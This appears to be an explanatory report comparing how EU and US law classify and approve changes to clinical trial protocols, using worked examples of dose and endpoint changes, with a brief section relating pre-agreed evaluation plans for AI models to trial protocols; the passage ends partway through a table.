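# Substantial and non-substantial changes to clinical trial protocols, urgent safety measures, and what they imply for AI evaluation plans

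## What is a trial protocol, and why is changing it regulated?

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a medicine, or something to compare it with, to find out whether the medicine works and what harm it does. The researchers follow a plan written in advance, called the protocol. Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the European Union's law on trials of medicines, a protocol describes a trial's objectives, design, methodology, statistical considerations and organisation. The term also covers later versions of the document. Nobody may start a trial in the EU until independent reviewers have examined the plan and the authorities have authorised it.

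Trials can last for years, though. Once authorised, they usually go through many changes, according to *Subsequent Modifications*, a guidance page from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (PEI), a German medicines regulator. Some changes affect the design or the drug, and others affect only the hospital or doctor involved. A few would make the original authorisation meaningless, while many are trivial, so the law has to distinguish between them.

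### What the document contains

The European Union requires a protocol to include nearly forty items. Some are administrative, such as the publication policy, while others define the trial itself. The sponsor has to state and justify the dose, and define who may and may not take part. The protocol also describes the measures against bias, usually randomisation, where chance decides who gets which treatment, and blinding, where participants or staff don't know who got which. It also specifies the primary endpoint, which is the main measurement used to judge the trial's result (survival after one year, say), the statistical methods, and the criteria for stopping early.

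The international standard for running trials is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under it, a protocol should give the planned number of participants, the reasons for that number, and the level of significance, meaning how strong a result must be before the researchers count it as more than luck.

How much of this a sponsor must specify depends on the stage of research. Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a drug in people. They are usually small and mostly concern safety and dose. Phases 2 and 3 test whether the drug works, in larger groups. The US rules, published in the eCFR, allow a Phase 1 protocol to be little more than an outline, with exact detail only on matters critical to safety, such as monitoring vital signs and blood chemistry. This leaves less to amend later. Phase 2 and 3 protocols must describe every aspect of the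 study.

### Who agrees to what

The sponsor is the company, institution or person that takes responsibility for starting a trial, managing it and arranging its funding. Under European Union law, the sponsor must make sure that the trial follows the protocol. It can hire contractors for any of the work, but it remains responsible. It must report a serious breach of the protocol within seven days of learning of it. In the United States, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and promises in it not to begin the trial before the application takes effect.

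Investigators, who are normally doctors, run the trial at each site. Before taking part, the eCFR rules require each of them to sign a statement promising to follow the current protocol, to tell the sponsor before changing anything, and to make no change without the ethics committee's approval. The statement allows exceptions to protect participants. The European Medicines Agency guideline also expects investigators to document every deviation from the protocol, even those they consider unimportant.

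An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, is the independent body that reviews a trial to protect the people in it. The same guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside the medical sciences and one with no tie to the institution running the trial. Members who depend on the sponsor or the investigator should not vote. After the first approval, the committee should continue to review the trial at intervals suited to the risk.

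In the EU, the regulator is the national authority of each country where the trial takes place. Once the application is complete, reviewers ordinarily have 45 days to assess it, and each country then has five more to decide. The assessors must be independent of the sponsor and of whoever pays for the trial, and they declare their financial interests every year. In the US, a trial can begin without explicit approval from the FDA, because an investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend the trial.

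Approval also constrains the regulator. Once EU reviewers have issued their final report on the scientific part of an application, national authorities cannot ask further questions about it. They can still revoke or suspend the authorisation, but only on justified grounds, and they must normally ask the sponsor or investigator for an opinion first. In the US, a sponsor can meet the FDA before Phase 3 and agree on the objectives and design of its main studies. Under the eCFR rules, studies that follow the agreement are presumed adequate, in objective and design, to support an application to sell the drug, unless a significant scientific development intervenes. A sponsor that departs from the agreed design may lose that presumption.

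### The two things approval protects

Article 3 of the European Union regulation allows a trial on two conditions. The rights, safety, dignity and well-being of participants must be protected and must "prevail over all other interests". The trial must also be designed to generate reliable and robust data. To check both conditions, reviewers weigh the risks and inconveniences to participants against the expected benefits, and examine the sample size, randomisation, comparison treatment and endpoints.

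Data quality is hard to separate from the protection of participants, so it is an ethical matter and not only the sponsor's concern. A trial is lawful in the EU only if the expected benefits, to the participants or to public health, justify the risks. If the data turn out to be worthless, much of that benefit disappears and the participants ran the risk for little or nothing. The European Medicines Agency guideline classes badly designed or badly run trials as unethical.

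A change made after approval can damage either interest while leaving the other alone.

Suppose reviewers authorise a drug trial at 10 milligrams a day, based on animal studies and an earlier trial at similar doses. Three months in, the sponsor raises the dose to 40 milligrams because it expects a clearer effect. It may well be right about the effect, but nobody outside the company has judged whether 40 milligrams is safe. The participants agreed to join after reading about the risks of 10 milligrams, so neither the approval nor their consent covers the higher dose.

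Suppose a trial of a heart drug has deaths within one year as its primary endpoint, and the researchers also record twenty other measures, from blood pressure to walking distance. Deaths turn out to be the same in both groups, but walking distance looks better on the drug. After seeing the results, the sponsor rewrites the protocol to make walking distance the primary endpoint and announces a success.

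If the drug does nothing, each measure still has a 5 percent chance of showing an apparent benefit through luck. If the twenty measures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real measures tend to be correlated, which changes the figure, but the chance would normally still be well above 5 percent. The sponsor has replaced the test that reviewers authorised, which a useless drug would rarely pass, with one that it would pass more often than not. The switch harms later patients who receive the drug, even though no trial participant took a bigger dose or had an extra needle because of it.

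If the sponsor had made the same edit before anyone had seen any results, because heart specialists had come to think walking distance was more informative, it could have been an improvement. It would still have been a large change worth reviewing, but not a way to manufacture a positive result. So a reviewer can't always judge a change by its wording alone, and also needs to know what the sponsor knew when making it.

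### Four ways to treat a change

Forbidding all changes to a protocol would be a bad rule, because researchers learn things during a trial, sometimes about dangers. The European Medicines Agency guideline calls for periodic review of current knowledge to see whether a trial needs modifying. The law allows changes but varies what has to happen before they take effect. Across the EU and US systems, there are four basic treatments.

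The strictest requirement is approval before a change is made. The sponsor applies, reviewers assess the change, and the trial continues under the old protocol until they agree. European Union law requires this for a "substantial modification", broadly a change likely to have a real effect on participants or the data. Examples include adding a trial site and replacing the lead investigator at an existing one.

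The next level down is notice, where the sponsor tells the authorities about the change but doesn't have to wait for an answer. The EU uses this for changes that are not substantial but still matter for supervising the trial, and sponsors enter them in a shared EU database.

Changes that only need to be recorded face even lighter requirements. The Norwegian medicines agency, DMP, instructs sponsors to document these changes continuously in the trial master file, the trial's permanent archive, without submitting them. The sponsor then lists them in the cover letter of its next application for a substantial modification. An authority may therefore learn of a change months later, or later still if no application follows.

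The last treatment, for urgent safety measures, puts action before justification. If an unexpected event threatens participants, the sponsor and investigator must act at once to protect them. Approval is meant to protect participants, so waiting for it here would defeat its purpose. In the EU, the sponsor and investigator then have at most seven days to notify the authorities of the event and of what they did. The US has a similar exception for apparent and immediate hazards.

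In the EU, the sponsor that wants to change a protocol is also the first to decide whether the change is substantial. CCMO's *Types of modifications*, a guidance page from the Dutch central committee on research involving human subjects, states that the sponsor makes this judgment using the definitions in the regulation.

### Too wide or too narrow

Most of the argument over these rules concerns how many changes should need approval first. Both mistakes are costly.

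If too many kinds of change need approval, harmless and helpful changes have to wait for review along with dangerous ones. In the European Union, reviewers have six days to check that an application for a substantial modification to the scientific part of a trial is complete and 38 days to assess it. Each country then has five days to decide, so the process can take up to 49 days. If the reviewers have questions, they can add up to 31 days, for a total of 80, and an incomplete application takes even longer. While the application is pending, the sponsor cannot apply to extend the trial to another country.

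Seven weeks may be a reasonable wait for a fourfold increase in dose, but it seems harder to justify for a new blood test that would catch liver damage sooner. A rule that sorts changes by subject will tend to delay both, since both concern safety. The US rules in the eCFR do something like this. They require a filing and IRB approval before a trial adds a test to improve safety monitoring, as well as before it drops one. One argument for this is that a test that seems purely beneficial can carry risks of its own, as a biopsy does. But participants go without the better monitoring in the meantime, unless the danger is pressing enough to count as an emergency.

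If the class of changes that need approval is too narrow, the sponsor can rewrite the approved plan without review, either at once or in steps. Under a rule that required approval only for doubling the dose, a sponsor could raise a 10-milligram dose by half, to 15, and later by half again, to 22.5. Neither increase would need approval, but participants would end up on more than twice the dose that reviewers had authorised. Any rule that applies to each change separately has this weakness.

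The two mistakes also differ in who notices them. A sponsor notices every week of delay and will complain about it. Nobody outside the company notices a missing review, because reviewers don't see the applications that sponsors never send. An authority that finds out can require the sponsor to modify the trial, or suspend it, but by then participants may have taken the higher dose, or the researchers may have seen the results. Complaints alone are therefore a poor guide to which changes should need review, because sponsors will nearly always complain that too many do.

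### Evaluation plans for AI models

AI developers can also agree on their tests beforehand. In this report, an evaluation plan is a document, agreed before testing, that sets out which tests an AI model will be given, how testers will run and score them, and which decisions will follow from which results.

An AI evaluation plan has to identify the model and list the tests, such as whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. It also has to specify the elicitation, meaning the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Finally, the plan needs a scoring method and at least one threshold, which is a result that requires a decision such as adding safeguards or not releasing the model.

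In an AI evaluation, the developer has roughly the same role as the sponsor of a drug trial. The reviewer might be an outside testing organisation, a government body, or a safety committee inside the company, though a committee that answers to the developer's own management would not be independent enough to meet trial law's standard for reviewers. A drug trial puts its own participants at risk, but many AI tests have no human participants and are meant mostly to protect people the model could affect after its release. Those people's safety depends on whether the test results are reliable.

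## How does EU law sort changes to an approved trial?

EU law sorts changes to an approved trial mostly by whether they meet its definition of a substantial modification. This is a change that comes after the authorities' decision on the trial and is "likely to have a substantial impact" on either participants' safety or rights or the data's reliability and robustness.

### Reading the definition

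The sentence starts with "any change to any aspect of the clinical trial", so it covers much more than the protocol. A new manufacturing process for the drug, a reworded consent form or a different hospital can all qualify. The regulation's preamble lists the areas covered: the trial's conduct, design and methodology, the medicines, the investigator and the site.

The definition refers to an "impact" on safety without saying that the impact must be harmful. Oddly, this means that the more a change improves safety, the more clearly it has to wait for approval. Article 54 makes an exception for emergencies by letting a sponsor take urgent safety measures at once, but restarting a trial after a safety halt needs approval.

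The word "likely" requires a prediction, because the sponsor has to classify a change before making it, when nobody knows its effect. The regulation doesn't say how probable an impact must be to count as likely. Suppose a new dosing schedule carries a 2 percent chance of a fatal heart problem. If "impact" means actual harm, the schedule isn't likely to have one, since 98 participants in 100 would be fine. The other reading treats safety as a matter of risk, and an extra 2 percent risk of death makes the trial much less safe for everyone in it, including those who come to no harm. The second reading seems better to me, but only because of the purpose of review. The first would exempt rare and severe dangers, which participants can't easily spot for themselves.

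Some of the surrounding texts omit the word "likely". The European Commission's (2012) proposal for the regulation described authorisation as necessary "if, and only if" a modification has a substantial impact, and the preamble has similar wording. Taken literally, this wording sets a test that nobody could apply in advance.

"Substantial" is even harder to interpret. The regulation doesn't define it, and using it to explain "substantial modification" is close to circular. Doubling a dose clearly counts as substantial. Raising it from 10 to 11 milligrams might not if the drug has a wide safety margin, but it might if slightly higher doses are toxic. Because the same change can be classified differently in different trials, no list of changes can fully replace judgement.

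A change that meets either part of the definition is substantial. The first part covers safety and rights, and a change can affect one without the other. If a sponsor decides to keep leftover blood samples for future research, participants face no new physical risk, but they gave their blood for a narrower purpose. The second part covers the reliability and robustness of the data. The regulation doesn't define these terms, but Article 6 lists what reviewers must consider when they assess them, such as the sample size and the endpoints. A change to anything on that list is an obvious candidate for a substantial modification, even if participants would never notice it.

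Article 15 counts adding a trial site, or replacing the principal investigator who leads the team at a site, as a substantial modification, so the sponsor doesn't need to apply the test to either change. Adding one hospital to a trial that already has forty probably makes little difference to the data, but the sponsor still needs approval. This is probably because somebody has to check each hospital and lead doctor, and the original reviewers could only check the ones in the application. Adding a country follows a separate procedure, which takes up to 52 days if the reviewers have no questions.

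The definition also doesn't specify what a change should be compared with. A sponsor that raises a dose in several small steps could compare each step with the previous one or with the dose that reviewers last authorised. The definition covers changes made after an official decision, which is some, though not conclusive, reason to use the last authorised version as the baseline.

### What the sponsor decides and what it submits

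The sponsor makes the first decision about whether a change is substantial. Chapter III of the regulation, which governs substantial modifications, has no step for requesting a ruling on this. When an application arrives, reviewers check whether it is complete and whether it concerns the part of the trial that the sponsor indicated, but they don't formally rule on whether the change is substantial.

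A sponsor that wrongly makes a change without applying for approval may be punished if an inspection or a later application reveals it. The regulation requires each country to set dissuasive penalties for breaches, including breaches of its safety provisions. Their deterrent effect presumably depends on how likely a breach is to be discovered.

Under Article 25, a sponsor applying for a substantial modification must clearly describe the change, give the reasons for it, provide supporting data where necessary, and explain the consequences for participants and for the data. Annex II, the European Parliament and Council's *Application Dossier for Substantial Modification* (2014), lists the required contents in detail. The sponsor submits the old and new wording in tracked changes, along with a clean extract and an explanation. If the changes are too widespread for that, it can submit a whole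 new document with a table of amendments.

The supporting information includes, where applicable, summaries of data and an updated assessment of the trial's overall risks and benefits. The sponsor describes possible consequences for current participants and for the evaluation of the results, and attaches any revised consent documents. In the cover letter, the sponsor must identify any information missing from the application form that might affect the risk to participants. By signing, the sponsor confirms that the information is complete and that it will run the trial as amended.

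Annex II requires sponsors to justify a new primary endpoint, but it does not separately require them to state what they already knew about the results when they chose it. Reviewers can ask for this information, and a careful sponsor would volunteer it.

One application can cover several changes, and several trials if they share a sponsor and a drug. This saves paperwork, but a routine change may have to wait while reviewers question a more controversial one in the same application.

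### Who reviews which changes

Reviewers assess every trial in two parts, and a modification goes to whichever part it affects.

Part I is mostly scientific and covers the expected benefits, the risks to participants, the manufacture and labelling of the drug, and the investigator's brochure, which collects what is known about the drug from laboratory, animal and human studies. When a trial runs in several countries, one of them leads the Part I assessment of the original application for all of them, and the same country leads on later modifications.

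Each country assesses Part II for its own territory. This part covers informed consent, recruitment, payments to participants, data protection, the handling of biological samples, and the suitability of the sites and staff. A change can fall under both parts. A new dose, for instance, may need both a scientific assessment and a new consent form.

The other countries can disagree with a favourable Part I conclusion only on limited grounds. A country can disagree if participants would receive worse treatment than they would under normal practice there, or if the change would infringe certain national laws, such as those on human cells or narcotics. It can also disagree over concerns about safety or the data, but only if it submitted them during the assessment. It must refuse the change if an ethics committee gives a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country under national law.

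If the lead country finds a Part I change unacceptable, that conclusion applies everywhere. The sponsor can't appeal it, according to the European Commission's guidance document *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025). But the sponsor can appeal if another country refuses a change that the lead country accepted.

### How long approval takes

For a Part I change, the ordinary maximum is 49 days: 6 to check the application, 38 to assess it and 5 for the national decisions. In a trial with several countries, the lead country has 19 of the 38 days to draft a report, all the countries then have 12 to review it together, and the lead country has the last 7 to finalise it.

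An incomplete application adds up to 15 days, because the sponsor gets 10 to complete it and the lead country gets 5 to check it again. If reviewers request more information, they can extend the assessment by up to 31 days: 12 for the sponsor to answer, 12 for the countries to review the answer and 7 for the lead country to finish its report. With both delays, the total is

6 + 15 + 38 + 31 + 5 = 95 days.

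The lead country can take another 50 days to consult experts if the trial involves an advanced therapy, such as a gene therapy, or a medicine made by certain biotechnological processes. That brings the maximum to 145 days.

A change that concerns only Part II can be slightly quicker because each country's 38 days include its decision. The ordinary maximum is 44 days, or 90 days with both delays.

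The European Commission expects that reviewers will generally have time to send the sponsor only one request for information, and advises them to limit it to critical issues that could otherwise lead to a rejection. A sponsor that gives a weak answer may not get another chance before the deadline.

### What happens when somebody misses a deadline

The consequences of silence depend on who is silent and at which step.

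| Step | Who misses the deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| First check of the application (6 days) | Authority | The application counts as complete |
| Completing the application (up to 10 days) | Sponsor | The application lapses |
| Second check (5 days) | Authority | The application counts as complete |
| Answering a request for information (up to 12 days) | Sponsor | The application lapses |
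| Part I assessment report (38 days, or longer if extended) | Lead country | Chapter III sets no consequence |
| Decision on a Part I change (5 days) | Any country concerned | The report's conclusion becomes that country's decision |
| Assessment and decision on a Part II change (38 days, or longer if extended) | Any country concerned | The change is authorised in that country |
| Decision on a change to both parts (5 days) | Any country concerned | The Part I conclusion becomes that country's decision on the application |

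Only Part II changes can go through without a conclusion from any reviewer. For a Part I change, a country that misses its deadline adopts the lead country's conclusion, which may be a refusal. Under the wording of Chapter III, if the lead country never finishes its report, the sponsor has to wait, because there is no conclusion to adopt and the five days for national decisions run from the date of the report.

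Suppose a sponsor wants to change both parts by raising the dose and rewriting the consent form to match. If the lead country approves the dose and Spain then misses its deadline, the lead country's conclusion becomes Spain's decision on the whole application. The new consent form is therefore authorised in Spain even if nobody there has finished assessing it.

In the preamble, the European Union explains that it kept approval by silence from the previous law to make sure that authorities meet their deadlines. It also wanted to give patients quick access to new treatments and keep Europe attractive for trials. The rule gives authorities a strong reason to answer on time, but when they don't, participants face the risks of a missing review. If silence meant refusal, sponsors would instead face delays they hadn't caused.

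### Changes that need no approval

The *Quick guide Clinical trials regulation No 536 2014* (2023), from EudraLex, the Commission's collection of medicines rules, divides non-substantial changes into those under Article 81(9) and all others.

Article 81(9) requires the sponsor to "permanently update" the EU database with changes that aren't substantial but are relevant to a country's supervision of the trial. "Permanently" presumably means continuously, since the article sets no deadline in days. The regulation doesn't define relevance to supervision, but a new contact person for the authorities' questions would be a plausible example, because an inspector would need to know about it even though it doesn't affect participants or data. Entries are public by default, with exceptions to protect personal data, commercial secrets and effective supervision.

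Authorities sometimes approve a trial or a modification on condition that the sponsor later provides material that doesn't exist yet, such as the minutes of the board that monitors safety data. According to European Commission guidance, uploading such material isn't in itself a substantial modification, so the sponsor can do it through the Article 81(9) process. If the material worries one of the countries involved, it can respond with a corrective measure and request a substantial modification. The upload therefore gives authorities a chance to call for a full review, which they wouldn't have if the sponsor only kept the material in its own archive.

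The remaining changes are non-substantial because they meet neither test. Chapter III and Article 81(9) contain no instructions for recording them. In their guidance, national agencies such as Norway's ask for a list of these changes in the next cover letter, although Annex II doesn't mention one. Reviewers may also see them as tracked changes in the next application, if it involves the same document.

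### How guidance fills the gaps

To classify a change, sponsors need more specific guidance than the words "likely" and "substantial". The main source is the Commission's Questions and Answers, whose Annex IV classifies changes to ongoing trials.

The document isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the regulation authoritatively. It still matters in practice because the group that endorses it consists of the regulation's national contact points. A sponsor that follows the annex can at least show that it relied on the authorities' own interpretation.

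Under Article 8, an authorisation expires in a country if no participant has joined there within two years, unless the sponsor gets an extension through the procedure for substantial modifications. Article 8 doesn't specify which part of the assessment the extension involves. According to a notice on the GMP Compliance website, *Clinical Trials Regulation*, Annex IV of version 6.9 classifies it as a substantial modification of Parts I and II, or of Part II only. The revision notes for version 7, from January 2025, mention changes to Annexes II and III but none to Annex IV.

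The Commission released version 7.2 on 27 March 2026. The CORE Reference Project's *News Summary March 2026* (2026), produced by a group of medical writers, lists three new questions in it, on submitting results, serious breaches and inspection reports from outside the EU. None of the three is about how changes are classified.

Other questions in the document show that the definition settles little on its own. The European Commission separately answers whether dropping a country is a substantial modification and whether an annual safety report is, apparently because sponsors ask often enough. The guidance also changes. The Commission warns that some official training material may reflect an earlier interpretation, in which case the published Questions and Answers apply. A sponsor that relies on old training material could therefore misclassify a change even though the regulation hasn't changed.

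The vague terms will probably remain, because the reform proposed in December 2025 keeps "likely", "substantial impact" and both limbs of the definition (Council of the EU, *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act*, 2026).

### Five changes to one trial

Suppose a trial of a heart drug is running in Germany, Spain and Poland, with Germany leading on Part I. Participants take 10 milligrams a day, and the primary endpoint is death within one year. The sponsor wants to make five changes and submits a separate application for each one that needs it.

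| Change | Class | Who reviews it first | Ordinary maximum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose to 20 milligrams and revise the consent form | Substantial | All three countries, with Germany leading on Part I | 49 days |
| Replace deaths with hospital admissions as the primary endpoint | Substantial | All three countries, with Germany leading on Part I | 49 days |
| Add a hospital in Kraków | Substantial | Poland | 44 days |
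| Issue the yearly update of the investigator's brochure, with no new safety finding | Not substantial | Nobody | None |
| Correct a misspelt word in the protocol | Not substantial | Nobody | None |

The higher dose is the easiest change to classify, because it clearly affects safety. It also affects the data, because some participants will have taken 10 milligrams for months before switching to 20, while others will take 20 from the start. The sponsor has to explain how it will analyse the two groups. Participants also have a right to understand the risks, so each country reviews the new consent form under Part II.

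The new endpoint meets only the data criterion. Participants take the same pills and may have the same tests, but the data will be used to answer a different question. If the consent form describes the trial as a study of survival, the sponsor will probably have to revise it too, because participants have a right to know the trial's objectives. The application would then involve Part II.

For the hospital in Kraków, the sponsor doesn't need to predict any impact, because Article 15 covers added sites. The suitability of a site is a Part II matter, so Germany and Spain take no part in the decision. If Poland misses its deadline, the hospital can join the trial without a decision.

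Changes to the brochure are harder to classify. If this year's version adds an animal study that confirmed earlier ones and updates the number of people who have taken the drug, neither limb applies, but the sponsor still has to decide whether Article 81(9) does. Reviewers assessed the brochure as part of the original application, and an inspector might want to know which version investigators should be using. Both are reasons to notify the authorities. But an update with nothing new about safety gives them little to supervise. The regulation's wording doesn't settle the question, so the sponsor has to turn to guidance.

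Whether the update contains a safety finding also matters. A brochure can include the reference safety information, which sets out the serious reactions that doctors already expect from the drug. Any other serious reaction counts as unexpected, and sponsors have to report suspected cases to the European Medicines Agency. If the sponsor added liver failure to the expected reactions, a later case might no longer count as unexpected, and the agency might not receive a report of it. There would be a good case for treating this edit as substantial, even though it is short.

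The misspelt word needs only a record and a mention in the next cover letter. But a correction's class depends on its effect. If the protocol gives the dose as 100 milligrams where the sponsor meant 10, the sponsor can't treat removing the extra zero as a spelling correction, because reviewers authorised 100 milligrams and investigators may be following it. If anyone has been taking that dose, the sponsor also has an emergency to deal with.

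## How do US rules sort changes to a trial of an investigational drug?

In the United States, a sponsor can make a large change to a drug trial once it has sent the change to the FDA and an institutional review board (IRB) has approved it. The FDA doesn't have to approve the change or even reply, but it can order the sponsor to stop if it objects strongly enough.

The central provision is 21 CFR 312.30 (title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 312.30). The FDA drafted it in its *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983) and adopted it, with revisions, in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987). The agency explains its reasons in both documents, and in the second it also answers comments from drug companies, health professionals and consumer groups. The rule has hardly changed since. The test, examples and conditions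 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protocol amendments* (2001) match those in the current eCFR text.

### Three kinds of protocol amendment

A sponsor reports changes by filing a protocol amendment labeled as a new protocol, a change in protocol or a new investigator. Each label has its own requirements.

One investigational new drug application (IND) can cover many studies of the same drug, and the sponsor files a new protocol for each study the IND doesn't already cover. The sponsor submits the whole protocol and briefly describes the most clinically significant differences from earlier ones. The first study under an IND has to wait 30 days unless the FDA clears it sooner. A later study can start as soon as the sponsor has filed the protocol and an IRB has approved it, even if it has a thousand participants and the first had thirty.

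To change an existing protocol, the sponsor must describe the change, identify the submission that contained the protocol, and cite any technical information that supports a clinically significant change. The FDA explained in 1987 that a sponsor who wants people to take a drug for much longer, for example, should cite the animal tests that support longer exposure.

The rules are lightest for new investigators, who can receive the drug and start work as soon as the sponsor adds them to the study. The sponsor then has 30 days to send the FDA the investigator's name and qualifications, along with details of the research facilities and the IRB. *Protocol Amendments*, a guidance page from the University of California, San Francisco, also tells sponsors to submit each investigator's signed statement and CV. Sponsors must collect the statement, but the FDA said in 1987 that they didn't have to submit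 it.

### Which changes in a protocol need an amendment?

In Phases 2 and 3, a sponsor has to file an amendment for any change that significantly affects the safety of participants, the scope of the investigation or the scientific quality of the study. In Phase 1, only a significant effect on safety counts. The eCFR rules give these examples:

- any increase in the dose, or in how long each person takes the drug, beyond the current protocol
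- a significant increase in the number of participants
- a significant change in design, such as adding or dropping a control group
- a new test or procedure meant to improve monitoring for side effects or reduce their risk
- dropping a test that monitors safety.

"Significantly" is about as vague as "substantial" in EU law, but the examples settle some hard cases. Any increase in dose counts, so a sponsor doesn't have to judge whether going from 10 to 11 milligrams matters. Raising the dose in small steps doesn't avoid the rule either, because each step needs its own filing. But only a significant increase in the number of participants counts, so a sponsor could perhaps avoid filing by adding people in batches that each look small.

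Researchers in Phase 1 often raise the dose to see how side effects change. The protocol has to state how they will choose the doses and the highest dose they plan to give. An increase within that plan isn't a change to the protocol, so the sponsor needs an amendment only to go beyond it.

The examples don't mention endpoints or statistical methods. A new primary endpoint would nearly always affect the scientific quality of a Phase 3 trial, but the sponsor has to work this out from the general test.

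One commenter asked why a sponsor should have to file an amendment to add a safety test, since such a test could only help participants. The FDA replied that it was responsible for reviewing significant changes independently, even when sponsors intended them to improve safety, and that filing didn't delay such changes. The new test still has to wait for IRB approval, though, unless it is needed to eliminate an immediate hazard.

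As in the EU, the sponsor is the first to decide how to classify a change. If it gets this badly wrong, the FDA can move to terminate the IND, which would end every study under it. One ground for termination is that researchers are running a trial in a "substantially different" manner from the protocols the FDA has received. The original proposal covered any departure from the protocol, but the FDA added the qualification after a commenter objected that minor departures shouldn't end a whole research programme.

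### Why Phase 1 is different

A sponsor that wants to drop the control group from a Phase 3 trial has to file an amendment first. In Phase 1, the sponsor can describe the change in its next annual report if dropping the group doesn't significantly affect anybody's safety.

The FDA's main reason was that most early investigations, about 80 percent by its 1987 figure, never resulted in an application to sell the drug, so it wasn't worth the resources to make sure each one had the best possible design. Phase 1 results also rarely decide whether the agency approves a drug, because larger trials supersede them. The FDA wanted researchers to be free to revise these studies as they learned from them. And Phase 1 exposes few people to the drug, generally 20 to 80.

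One commenter argued that badly designed experiments expose people to unreasonable risks and are therefore unsafe by definition. The FDA accepted that some poor studies might go ahead, but thought this unlikely and pointed out that it would still have reviewed them for safety. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a study can pass that review and still waste the volunteers' time and blood if nobody can learn anything from it.

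But the exemption applies only to filing with the FDA. The FDA noted that investigators may still have to report a Phase 1 change to their IRB even when the sponsor doesn't have to report it to the agency.

In 1983, the FDA observed that most sponsors were submitting Phase 1 protocols with the detail expected in later phases, and that neither sponsors nor its own staff fully appreciated the flexibility already available. Its current guidance may not help much, because the summary in *IND Application Reporting* lists safety, scope and scientific quality together, without the caveat that only safety counts in Phase 1. A sponsor that relied on this page alone would file more amendments than the law requires.

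### Filing and going ahead

A sponsor can make a significant change once it has submitted the change to the FDA and the IRB has approved it, in either order. Several commenters read the 1983 draft as requiring the IRB's review first, so the FDA rewrote it. If the IRB approves a change on Monday and the sponsor submits it to the FDA on Tuesday morning, the change can take effect that afternoon.

One commenter wanted the FDA to answer requests for comment within 15 days so that trials wouldn't stall. The FDA declined to set a deadline, saying that sponsors didn't need its approval, so the lack of a response shouldn't in itself hold up a trial. A sponsor that wants comments has to ask for them and list specific questions. The FDA's answers are only advice unless it also orders a halt. The agency wrote this into the rules because some sponsors had apparently treated its deficiency letters as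 binding.

The word "application" in "investigational new drug application" (IND) is misleading. A commenter suggested calling it a "notice" because nobody has to approve it. The FDA kept the familiar name but defined it as a synonym for the old official name, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug".

Under this system, an important amendment can take effect while it sits unread among dozens of routine ones, so the format of a filing matters. In 1987, the FDA complained that amendments were arriving badly formatted, out of order and sometimes unintelligible. It now requires amendments to be clearly labeled. It also told sponsors not to list every difference between the old and new protocols, because a full list would obscure the major changes.

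### What the IRB has to approve

The IRB must approve many more changes than those that go to the FDA. Investigators promise not to make any change, however minor, without IRB approval, except in an emergency. In this respect the US is stricter than the EU, where non-substantial changes need no approval.

To keep the workload manageable, 21 CFR 56.110 lets an IRB use an expedited procedure for minor changes to research it has already approved, during the approval period of at most a year. The chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, can approve a change for the board but can't reject it. If they don't approve it, the full board decides. The board must also have a way to keep its other members informed about expedited approvals. The regulation doesn't define "minor", so each IRB decides which changes qualify.

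Different sites in a trial can also have different IRBs. The same amendment may then take effect in one hospital weeks before another.

### How the FDA stops a change

The FDA mainly stops a change by imposing a clinical hold, which it can do before a study starts or at any time afterwards. When it puts an ongoing study on hold, the sponsor can't recruit anybody else to take the drug. Participants already taking it should stop, unless the FDA specifically allows them to continue for their safety.

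In any phase, the FDA can impose a hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the IND doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the investigator's brochure is misleading. In Phases 2 and 3, it can also impose a hold if the protocol is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The FDA estimated in 1983 that limiting Phase 1 holds to the grounds that apply in any phase would reduce the number of commercial INDs on hold by about 30 percent.

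The design standard is deliberately hard to meet. The FDA described it as a substantial burden on the agency, meant to prevent halts over trivial or easily corrected problems. A change that turns a good study into a mediocre one probably wouldn't meet that standard.

The FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can then give the order by telephone, followed by a written explanation within 30 days. Some commenters wanted more protection for sponsors, such as 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, or no hold on other grounds until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused, arguing that its procedures had to be quick and informal because a sponsor could change the direction of a study without giving the agency time to prepare.

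Once a hold is in place, the sponsor can no longer treat the FDA's silence as permission to proceed. The FDA has 30 days to answer a complete response from the sponsor, but even if it misses that deadline, the trial can't resume until the agency tells the sponsor that the hold is over.

### Changes that go into other reports

Sponsors use an information amendment to report information that doesn't belong in a protocol amendment but is too important to leave for a yearly summary, such as new toxicology or chemistry data or the early end of a study. Where feasible, they should send these amendments no more than once every 30 days.

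Manufacturing changes can fall into this category. One commenter argued that a sponsor shouldn't have to report a move to larger-scale production if the drug's formula stayed the same. The FDA disagreed, because new equipment can alter properties such as how a tablet dissolves, and therefore how much of the drug reaches the body.

The sponsor must send the FDA an annual report within 60 days of each anniversary of the date the IND took effect. The report describes significant Phase 1 protocol changes that the sponsor hasn't already reported, revisions to the investigator's brochure, and significant manufacturing changes. If a sponsor changes a Phase 1 protocol just after one anniversary, the FDA may not find out for about fourteen months.

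The FDA may learn of minor changes to a study's design even later, when the sponsor applies to sell the drug. If the sponsor never applies, the agency may never hear of them.

### The same five changes under US rules

Suppose the heart drug trial from the EU example is a Phase 3 trial in Boston and Chicago, and the sponsor wants to add a hospital in Denver instead of Kraków. None of the five changes needs the FDA's approval.

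| Change | Filing with the FDA | IRB approval first? | Ordinary maximum wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose from 10 to 20 milligrams and revise the consent form | Protocol amendment before the change | Yes | 49 days |
| Replace deaths with hospital admissions as the primary endpoint | Protocol amendment before the change | Yes | 49 days |
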